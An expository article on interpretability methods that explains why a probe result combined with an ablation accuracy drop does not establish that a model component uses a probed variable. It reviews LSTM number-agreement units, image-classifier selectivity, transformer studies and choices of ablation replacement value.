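# What Ablation Accuracy Drops Show About Which Model Components Encode a Probed Variable

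## What is being claimed when a probe result and an ablation result are reported together?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network produces its outputs by examining, and sometimes changing, the numbers inside it. A network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model takes the start of a sentence and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Doing this well requires information such as the tense of the sentence or whether its subject is singular, and researchers want to find where the activations encode it.

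Researchers commonly train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations of one part of a network. They also disable, or ablate, that part and measure how much worse the network does at a task. They often report both results together and conclude that the part is causally responsible for the property. Whether this follows depends on what "responsible" means, because the word covers several claims that need different evidence.

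### The example: "greets" or "greet"

The unfinished sentence "the boy near the cars" can continue with "greets" but not "greet", because an English verb agrees with its subject, here "boy". A model that matches the verb to the last noun, "cars", gets it wrong. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used sentences of this kind to study an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and guessing gives 50%.

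The probed variable, Z, is the grammatical number of the subject, singular or plural. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, uses the same variable because linguists understand it well, which makes it easy to state hypotheses about how a model passes it from subject to verb.

A component, c, is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of neurons). In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, it may also be an attention head, which moves information from one word position to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each attention head and each block of neurons in a transformer adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream.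 Transformers suit this kind of work because a researcher can alter one term of that sum and let the rest of the computation continue.

To probe c for Z, one runs the network on many sentences, stores the activation $h$ of c for each, labels each with the subject's true grammatical number, and fits a classifier to predict the label from $h$. The classifier is usually linear, $\hat{z} = g(Wh + b)$, where the probe learns $W$ and $b$, and the function $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, Z is decodable from c.

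To ablate c, one replaces its activation with a value $a$ that does not depend on the current sentence, and runs the rest of the network as usual. Zero is the simplest value, and the choice matters more than it may seem. The accuracy drop is then

$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{c \leftarrow a}),$$

where $f$ is the intact network and $f_{c \leftarrow a}$ the network with c ablated. Lakretz and colleagues did this to all 1,300 units in the two hidden layers of their LSTM, one at a time. On sentences like "the boy near the cars", zeroing unit 988 took accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, a drop of 33 points. On the mirror image, "the boys near the car", zeroing unit 776 took it from 92.0% to 48.0%. No other unit consistently brought the network down to chance on the difficult sentences.

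### The argument and four things it might mean

The usual argument goes like this:

- A probe predicts Z accurately from the activations of c.
- Ablating c lowers accuracy on a task that needs Z.
- Therefore c is causally responsible for Z.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes the version in which c is the direction the probe found, and calls it "a default step in probing pipelines". Researchers infer that the network relies on the information the probe picked up if accuracy drops a lot, and that the network can do without that information if accuracy barely changes.

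There is a gap in the argument that one can see from the definitions alone. Probe accuracy does not involve the verb: it compares the probe's guess with the number of the subject. The accuracy drop does not involve Z: no term in the formula for $\Delta_c$ refers to it. The conclusion is about a link between the two, and neither measurement contains that link. It helps to write out what "responsible" could mean:

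1. c matters for the task. Change c, and the network picks the right verb form less often.
2. c carries Z. Someone who saw only the activation of c could tell whether the subject is singular.
3. The network uses Z as carried by c. Later parts of the network take the number of the subject from c and favour "greets" or "greet" accordingly.
4. c is the only place, or the main place, where the network carries Z.

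The probe tests whether component c carries information about the variable Z, and the ablation tests whether the model's accuracy depends on c. People who report both usually want to know whether the model uses the information about Z in c, and they often write as if they had also shown that c is the main place where the model encodes Z.

### What probe accuracy shows

Even the modest claim that c carries Z takes work to establish, because a probe itself learns from its training data. Suppose the training sentences contain "boy", "boys", "guy" and "guys" many times. A probe that can recognise the word from the activation can memorise which of these words are plural. It would then score well even if the network did not represent number as such.

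Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label fixed wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict it. In the running example "boy" and "boys" might both come out as "plural". Grammar is no help here, so a probe can only succeed by memorising. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

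$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The main test was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could also memorise most of the random ones. Which of ELMo's layers looked better also depended on the measure. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

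Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for part-of-speech tagging that maps each distinct word to a random tag. But they have drawn objections. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single label in a control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task does not much resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to properties of sentences. In the running example,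 the current word just before the verb is "cars", but the number being probed is that of the subject, an earlier word, so a control would have to attach its random labels to the subject noun.

None of these repairs shows whether the network uses the information the probe extracts. Belinkov attributes this problem to how the two models are trained. The network learns its task first, and the probe then learns a different task from the network's frozen activations, so nothing in the procedure tests for use. The clearest evidence that the network may not use the information comes from an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, summarised in Belinkov's review. They built training data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict it from the resulting model.

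Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, use a term from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina", for a related problem. If each stage of a system gets its input only from the stage before, any information a decoder finds in a late stage was already present in the earlier ones. A strong enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects.

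### The case for intervening

A network may read the subject's number from c, or it may read it elsewhere and keep an unused copy in c. A probe cannot distinguish these cases, because its accuracy may be the same in both. An experimenter can often tell them apart by setting c to zero, because erasing an unused copy leaves the verb unchanged. This is the basic reason researchers moved from observing activations to changing them.

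Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe and defend the shift from observing attention heads to intervening on them. Early studies plotted attention weights, which measure how strongly a head draws on each word, and treated the plots as explanations. Then Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could give the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often changed little. Kadem and Zheng conclude that causal claims need interventions, and that if removing a head degrades performance, "that head must have been contributing causally".

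They have a good case, and it is stronger for a neural network than it would be in most sciences. A researcher can run the same sentence through the same weights twice and change only c, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Everything computed before c is identical in both runs, so no hidden common cause can explain a difference in the output. The drop may not hold beyond the sentences tested, but Lakretz and colleagues had 600 sentences in each condition, and a fall of 33 points over that many is too large to be a sampling accident.

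Interventions can also target the probed variable itself. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues probed a language model for subject number, then used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's activations. Ordinary language modelling hardly changed, but performance on sentences designed to test agreement improved, which suggests that this probe had found something the model used. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a contrasting result for models trained on balanced brackets. Nesting depth remained decodable, but ablating the directions aligned with the probe had almost no effect on behaviour, whereas blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket made performance collapse.

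Researchers now routinely combine correlation with ablation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ranked attention heads by how sensitive they were to content or to abstraction, then zeroed the top-ranked heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of randomly chosen ones.

So a reliable drop does show a causal effect, that of replacing c's entire activation with something else. Kadem and Zheng therefore accept that when a head serves several functions, ablation shows that the head is important but not which function makes it important.

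### Why the two results do not add up to use

Suppose c is an attention head whose output has two coordinates: Z, the grammatical number of the subject, and S, which marks whether the current word is inside a phrase such as "near the cars". Later layers ignore Z because they get the subject's number from another head, but they use S to avoid treating "cars" as the subject. A probe on c recovers the subject's number perfectly. Zeroing c removes S, so the network treats "cars" as the subject and gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets", and accuracy drops sharply on the sentences that test agreement. Both results are what we would expect if the network used the copy of Z in c, even though it never did.

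The example is artificial, but real networks contain the necessary parts. Lakretz and colleagues found a unit in their LSTM that tracks whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb, and this unit has strong connections to the units that store number. Such a unit can affect agreement by tracking sentence structure, regardless of what information it carries about number.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) interprets one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as local support for the answer, although the ablation and probe results together could suggest a head for arithmetic. Zeroing the head damaged the model's answers to arithmetic prompts more than its answers to other prompts, and a linear readout could recover task information from the head. But restoring the head's normal activations only over the words of the prompt repaired just 2% of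 the damage. The head affected the output while the model was producing the answer, and further tests showed that the damage to exact outputs was not specific to arithmetic.

An ablation would be evidence about whether the model uses the Z in c if it removed Z and left everything else unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) lists these as two requirements from earlier work: the intervention must be complete with respect to the property and selective with respect to unrelated information. Zeroing a whole component removes any unrelated information along with Z.

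Claiming that c is the main place for Z also requires examining the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong causal effect may account for only a small part of a mechanism. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that c computes Z. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer hurts performance even if the network does its part-of-speech processing several layers later.

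Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on every unit except 776 and 988, and it could still decode the subject's number for several words after the subject appeared. Once a second noun, "cars", appeared, the remaining units encoded that noun's number instead. Ablating any single unit did little harm on easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", where the subject and verb are close together. Units 776 and 988 are the main place where the network stores subject number when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

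## Do probing and ablation point to the same components?

Combining a probe with an ablation would be fairly safe if the two methods usually identified the same components. To check this, one can rank a network's components by how well a classifier can read the variable from each, rank them again by how much damage ablating each one does, and compare the two rankings. The agreement is very close in the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues, poor in image classifiers, and somewhere in between in large language models.

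### Two number units in an LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues first identified the units whose ablation reduced accuracy, then investigated what those units encoded. They built most of their test sentences from templates so that they could set the grammatical number of the subject and the second noun independently, and they added sentences from real text. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. A dash means that the ablation reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

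| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car … | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars … | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car … | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars … | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

On the template sentences, unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this split. The bottom row also shows that the size of the accuracy drop depends on the test set. Without unit 988, the network was close to chance on "the boy near the cars" but lost less than 10 points on real text, presumably because the nearest noun gives the right answer in most real sentences.

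The next step was to look inside the two units. An LSTM unit stores a value $C_t$, which it updates at every word $t$, and passes on an output $h_t$:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value a unit keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new information $\tilde{C}_t$ it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much it passes to the rest of the network. All three lie between 0 and 1. To carry the grammatical number of "boy" past "cars", a unit should let in new information at "boy", then keep its input gate shut and its forget gate near 1 until the verb is due, and then open its output gate. Units 776 and 988 both do this, except that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries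 the number.

The outgoing weights also fit. Each unit feeds an output layer with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The weights from units 776 and 988 to singular verb forms cluster separately from those to plural forms, with signs that favour the correct form. Two arbitrarily chosen units show no such split. These weights are better evidence than either the decoding or the accuracy drop that the network uses the number stored in these units, because they trace the path from the stored number to the verb.

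Decoding singles out the same two units, 776 and 988, but only if the classifier is tested once the second noun has appeared. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from activity at the subject, then tested it at every other word, using only sentences whose two nouns differ in number. The classifier stayed accurate throughout with either number unit alone, but its score fell to nearly 0, where 0.5 is chance, with the remaining units, which switch to the number of "cars" once that word appears. A probe trained and tested on the word "boy" would have found number throughout the network and would not have distinguished 776 or 988 from the other units.

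No single ablation had much reduced accuracy on the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of the switching units, all in the second layer, whose outgoing weights separated singular from plural verbs. Ablating these ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units, of which they tested 1,000. Single-unit ablation had therefore missed a mechanism that decoding had detected. It is still unclear how the ten units interact with the two long-range units, which nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. Interference from the ten units may explain those errors.

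In one part of the study, Lakretz and colleagues reversed the order, probing first and then ablating. A linear regression predicted syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word, from the activity of all units, and explained 85% of the variance. They then ablated the units with unusually large regression weights together. On "the boy near the cars" this did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size ($p < 0.001$), while on "the boys near the car" the result was borderline ($p = 0.052$). The probe had found a group that mattered, but only one of its units, the one that tracks intervening phrases (unit 1150), had interpretable activity. Its weights to the forget gates of the number units are strongly positive and those to their input gates strongly negative, as needed to keep a number stored until the verb.

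Because a result from one network could be a fluke, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the ablations in Italian on 20 LSTMs in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. One was an existing model, and they trained the other 19 on the same text from different random starting weights. They ranked the 1,300 units of each model by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun, every model fell to chance with at most three units ablated, and average accuracy across models reached chance at two. In 19 of the 20 models, the top units showed the same gate behaviour as the English ones. In seven of those models, a single unit used positive values for one grammatical number and negative values for the other, whereas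 the English network had a separate unit for each. Gender agreement between subject and adjective, which English lacks, depended on about three units.

When more units were ablated, the Italian models fell below chance because they chose the singular verb for most plural subjects. This default makes accuracy on singular subjects hard to interpret, since a network that falls back on the singular will score well on them even if it has not stored the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism in these models as mainly one for plurals.

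### Selective units in image classifiers

Work on image classifiers had reached the opposite result a year before the English LSTM study, with a simpler measure than a probe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each unit by its class selectivity,

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

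where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, a difference between two probe accuracies, is unrelated.) They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased.

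Morcos and colleagues found that ablating more selective units did not generally do more harm. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. A 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection showed no benefit from selectivity either. Because a unit that carries a little information about every class has low selectivity, they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which includes that information, and got similar results. They concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network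 works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion. Their networks included AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

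When Zhou and colleagues scored damage by the worst-hit class, selective units did turn out to be more important. A classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class could also predict which class ablating that unit would hurt most. It was right 38% of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. Worst-class scores should be read with a little caution, since the largest of 365 noisy differences will be large even if the ablation has no class-specific effect. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space at random and ablated directions in the rotated space. This caused less worst-class damage than ablating the network's own units.

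Much of the disagreement was therefore about which examples to use when measuring the damage. Bed detection matters for a few classes, so averaging over 365 classes hides its effect, just as real text hid the effect of unit 988. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. If a probe reads the subject's number, the corresponding accuracy drop should be measured on sentences where that number determines the answer.

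Even when damage was measured class by class, readability did not reliably predict it. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct comparison, which used actual probes and ablated groups of units instead of single ones in four networks trained on ImageNet. For a given class, such as the junco (a small bird), the researchers scored every unit in a layer by how much more it responds to juncos than to other images, and by its average activity. They divided the units into a four-by-four grid on these two scores, with the same number of units in each cell. For each cell, they trained a linear probe to recognise juncos from its units alone. They also ablated the whole cell and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

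Probe accuracy was highest in two regions of the grid: cells whose units respond strongly to the class, and cells whose units respond to everything except the class. In all four networks, ablation did the most damage in one corner, where units were both selective for the class and very active, though other cells also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. Ablating the cells that respond to everything except the class had almost no effect on recognition of the class. The damage varied greatly by class. Ablating the corner cell of one layer lowered the correct answer's rank by almost 300 places for bookcases, while ablating any cell in any layer lowered it by no more than 60 for juncos. Hayne and colleagues suggest that linear probes are somewhat useful in practice because the units they highlight overlap with those that matter.

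### Why the rankings come apart

A toy calculation gives most of the reasons. Let $z$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and let unit $i$ have the activation

$$h_i = a_i + s_i z + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $a_i$ is its average, $s_i$ is the strength of the number signal, and $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The network picks the plural verb when the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$ passes a threshold. The best possible probe on unit $i$ alone then has accuracy $\Phi(|s_i|/\sigma_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the unit to zero removes

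$$w_i h_i = w_i a_i + w_i s_i z + w_i \varepsilon_i$$

from the sum. The downstream weight $w_i$ has no influence on the probe, and neither does the absolute size of the signal, because only its ratio to the noise counts.

Suppose unit A has $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, unit B has $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$, and both have weight 1. A probe on A is almost never wrong, while a probe on B is right 84% of the time. But ablating A reduces the average margin in favour of the correct verb by only 0.1, while ablating B reduces it by 2. A therefore ranks above B by probe accuracy but below it by ablation effect. A would still have the higher probe accuracy if its weight were zero.

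The term $w_i a_i$ is the same for every sentence. Removing a unit with a high average activation can therefore reduce accuracy by pushing every answer towards the same verb, even if the unit carries no number signal. Setting a very active unit to zero is also a bigger change than setting a less active one to zero, so some of the apparent importance of active units in Hayne and colleagues' grid may come from the method of ablation. This may also be why ablating the cells that respond to everything except juncos did no harm. Those units are nearly inactive when the image is a junco, which is informative to a probe but means that setting them to zero changes almost nothing.

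Redundancy can also make probing and ablation disagree. If three units each contribute 2 to the margin for the correct verb, and we ignore noise, ablating any one of them leaves a margin of 4 and the same answer. All three then show an accuracy drop of zero, although the network uses every one. The remedy is to ablate groups, as with the ten short-range units in the LSTM, but researchers have to choose the groups. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs, and Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable.

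Probing also doesn't give a single ranking of neurons to compare with ablation results. Researchers often train one probe on a whole layer and rank neurons by their weights in the probe. Sajjad and colleagues explain that these weights depend on the penalty used to keep the probe simple. An L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, concentrates the weight on a few neurons. An L2 penalty, on the sum of squares, spreads it over neurons that vary together. If two neurons carry identical signals, an L1 probe may well ignore one of them, even though the network relies on both equally.

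Sometimes a probe cannot rank components because it is equally accurate on all of them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, while the effect of interventions was concentrated at layer 5. A probe restricted to one direction pointed to a band of sixteen early layers that includes layer 5, but it did not single out layer 5.

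### Transformers

The closest modern counterpart to the LSTM study is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns number agreement, in sentences such as "the key to the cabinet is". The researchers examined Pythia-1b, a transformer with 128 attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its average over many sentences and measured the gap in log probability between the right and the wrong verb. Ablating a single head in layer 13 shrank the gap by 67%, from 3.48 to 1.15. Almost all of the head's effect ran through one direction in its output. The gap did not shrink when they replaced everything except that direction with its average.

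They then asked what the relevant neurons encode, as in the LSTM study. They found candidates mainly by using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the verb, and confirmed them by intervening. The ten neurons they kept at the subject noun are very active when the noun is plural, but when it is singular they are about as active as on words that are not nouns. So here too, components that mattered for agreement carried number in a readable form.

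But the most important head changed during training. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-1b already chose the right verbs 99.0% of the time, and this depended almost entirely on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become more important than either of them, with no matching change in accuracy. Yao and colleagues saw similar shifts in ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, and none of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A list of important components therefore applies to one set of weights and may not hold for an earlier or later checkpoint, even one that behaves almost identically.

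Both agreement studies start with components that matter and then look for grammatical number in them. The harder test is to start with components from which the variable can be read and then ablate them. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven language models and 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing those units lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of units.

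The drops behind that average vary widely across models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average is 3.9. Caution is also warranted because the units selected from two halves of the data were almost identical for some phenomena but overlapped by only 63% for others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how reliably units were identified and how much accuracy fell when they were ablated.

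In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared a readability ranking of attention heads with a causal ranking in 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models completed abstract patterns, for example continuing "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk". The readability score measured how closely a head's outputs follow the abstract pattern, regardless of the words, language or answer format. The causal score measured how much inserting a head's output from an intact prompt into a scrambled prompt raises the probability of the correct answer. They then zeroed heads starting from the top of each ranking and measured how much more performance dropped than when they zeroed the same number of random heads.

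The largest extra loss was 42.6 points for the causal ranking and 20.7 points for the pattern ranking. The comparison favors the causal ranking because it selects heads for their effect on the answer, which is very similar to what ablation measures. The pattern ranking had no such advantage, but it still beat random selection in all 17 models. Heads that represent the pattern tend to matter for the task, but the pattern ranking misses many of the heads that matter most.

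The toy calculation suggests that a probe ranking should improve if it takes the size of activations into account, and *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this directly. It uses Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and a probe for whether a statement is true. The components are features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. One ranking orders the features by how well their directions line up with the probe. Another uses the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature.

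Of the top 100 features in each ranking, 12 appeared in both, which is about twenty times more than chance would give but still a small minority. Ablating 16 features from the overlap flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for 16 random features. The gap narrowed when one half of the statements was used for the rankings and the other half for the ablations, with 12.2% flipped for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features. A third ranking, which weighted each feature's alignment with the probe by how active the feature is, gave the most useful result for anyone who has a probe and wants to know where to intervene. Ablating its top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, more than ablating the overlap did, though this ranking used no information about the model's behaviour.

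In a deep network, mismatches can depend on whether later layers still use the information, as well as on activation size. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The transformer keeps one activation vector for each image patch and a summary vector that determines the answer. Huang and Chang used interchange interventions instead of ablations. In the middle layers, inserting a shape's vector from a two-shape image at the same place in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but a probe on such vectors recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but swapping the vectors had no effect.

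The summary vector behaved in a similar way. A probe could read the count from it by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention may still be reading from the patches in the middle layers, so a faint trace of the count there can affect the answer. It may also still be overwriting the summary vector, so a value inserted there does not last. By the final layers, the patches hold a clear copy of the count that nothing downstream reads. The images were synthetic and the swaps covered only 20 pairs, but in this model a probe would make both kinds of error, ranking a component low when it affects the answer and high when it does not.

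Timing probably also explains part of why ablating what the probe had found did so little in models trained on balanced brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* compared those ablations with random ones of the same size. Removing two dimensions that encode the distance between brackets did not lower accuracy, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by 20 points on average. With eight dimensions, the losses were 1.5 and 48.5 points respectively. The probe had read the activations after the last block, when attention had already found the matching bracket, so these figures alone don't show that the model makes little use of distance. Removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, reduced the share of attention on the matching bracket by about 0.8 from a starting point near 1.

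## What exactly does an ablation change, and what can accuracy show?

The formula for the accuracy drop does not specify which value $a$ should replace the component's activation. A network has no setting for "this component is absent", so the researcher has to pick a value, and the later layers compute with it as they would with any other activation. This choice can determine whether a component looks essential or irrelevant.

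### Four replacement values

Let $h_c(x)$ be the activation of component c on sentence $x$, and let $X'$ be a sentence drawn at random, independently of $x$. Four replacements are in common use or have been proposed:

| Method | Replacement for $h_c(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | How does the network do with c switched off? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[h_c(X')]$ | How does it do if c gives its average output every time? |
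| Resample ablation | $h_c(X')$ | How does it do if c's output comes from another sentence? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f_{c \leftarrow a}(X), f(X))$ | How well could it do with no information from c about the current sentence? |

In the last row, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's. This method comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

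To see how zero and mean ablation differ, it helps to split the activation into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

$$h_c(x) = \mu_c + \delta_c(x),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average and $\delta_c(x)$ is the deviation from it on this sentence. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only $\delta_c(x)$. Anything c encodes about the subject's number is in $\delta_c(x)$, because $\mu_c$ is the same for every sentence. So mean ablation is closer to the question a probe raises, while zero ablation suits someone who wants to know whether they could delete the component. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation barely separated its groups of heads, and it treats a large drop only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal".

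The effect of mean ablation depends on which sentences are averaged. If every sentence stops just before a verb, the mean keeps whatever those sentences share, including any signal that a verb comes next. If nine in ten subjects are singular, the mean lies close to the singular value and pushes the network towards "greets". Li and Janson found a subtler problem when they computed a separate mean for each word position. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the mean there was that prompt's own activation, and substituting it changed nothing. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

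Resampling uses values that c produces, but it can insert false information. Suppose c is the only place a network stores the subject's number. If the replacement comes from a sentence with the other number, the network will choose the wrong verb with high confidence, which is worse than having no information about the number. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. Without that information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it receives the activation from the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

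### A case where zero and mean ablation disagree

Take a toy network that chooses the plural verb when a score $S$ is above zero:

$$S = h_A + h_B + n - 5, \qquad h_A = 5 + 0.5z, \qquad h_B = 2z.$$

Here $z$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $n$ is defined the same way for the second noun, a distractor. Component A has a high average and a weak number signal, while component B has an average of zero and a strong number signal. The test set has 100 sentences, half with plural subjects. The two nouns agree in number in 80 sentences and differ in the other 20, of which ten have a plural subject and ten a singular one.

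The intact score is $2.5z + n$, which always has the sign of $z$, so all 100 answers are right. Setting A to zero gives $2z + n - 5$, which is never above $-2$. The network then picks the singular verb every time and gets 50 sentences right. Setting A to its mean of 5 gives $2z + n$, and every answer is right again. B's mean is zero, so both ablations of B give the same score, $0.5z + n$. The verb then agrees with the second noun, and 80 answers are right.

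| | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 50 points | 20 points |
| Mean ablation | 0 points | 20 points |

Zero ablation ranks A first and mean ablation ranks B first. A probe would read number perfectly from either component, since this example has no noise. Someone who probed A and then zeroed it would see perfect probe accuracy and a 50-point drop in the model's accuracy, but the drop would come from removing the constant 5, which has nothing to do with number.

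### Inputs the later layers never met in training

The network depends on the constant in A because the rest of the network was fitted around it. Real networks also have parts like this. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied register tokens, which are extra vectors that some image models process alongside the patches of the image. Zeroing the four registers of DINOv3 after every layer lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they instead replaced the registers with the average register, 62.0% with random noise of the same mean and variance, and 62.0% with the registers of a different image.

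A probe could also read the image's class from individual registers, and zero ablation lowered accuracy by 36.6 points, so both premises of the usual argument held. Yet the model classified just as well with another image's registers. Its accuracy depended on having something register-like in those positions, but not on the information about the image being classified. Mean ablation can still detect real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the summary token, which the classifier reads directly, with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Their tests used fixed features from the models, so they don't show whether registers would matter more after further training.

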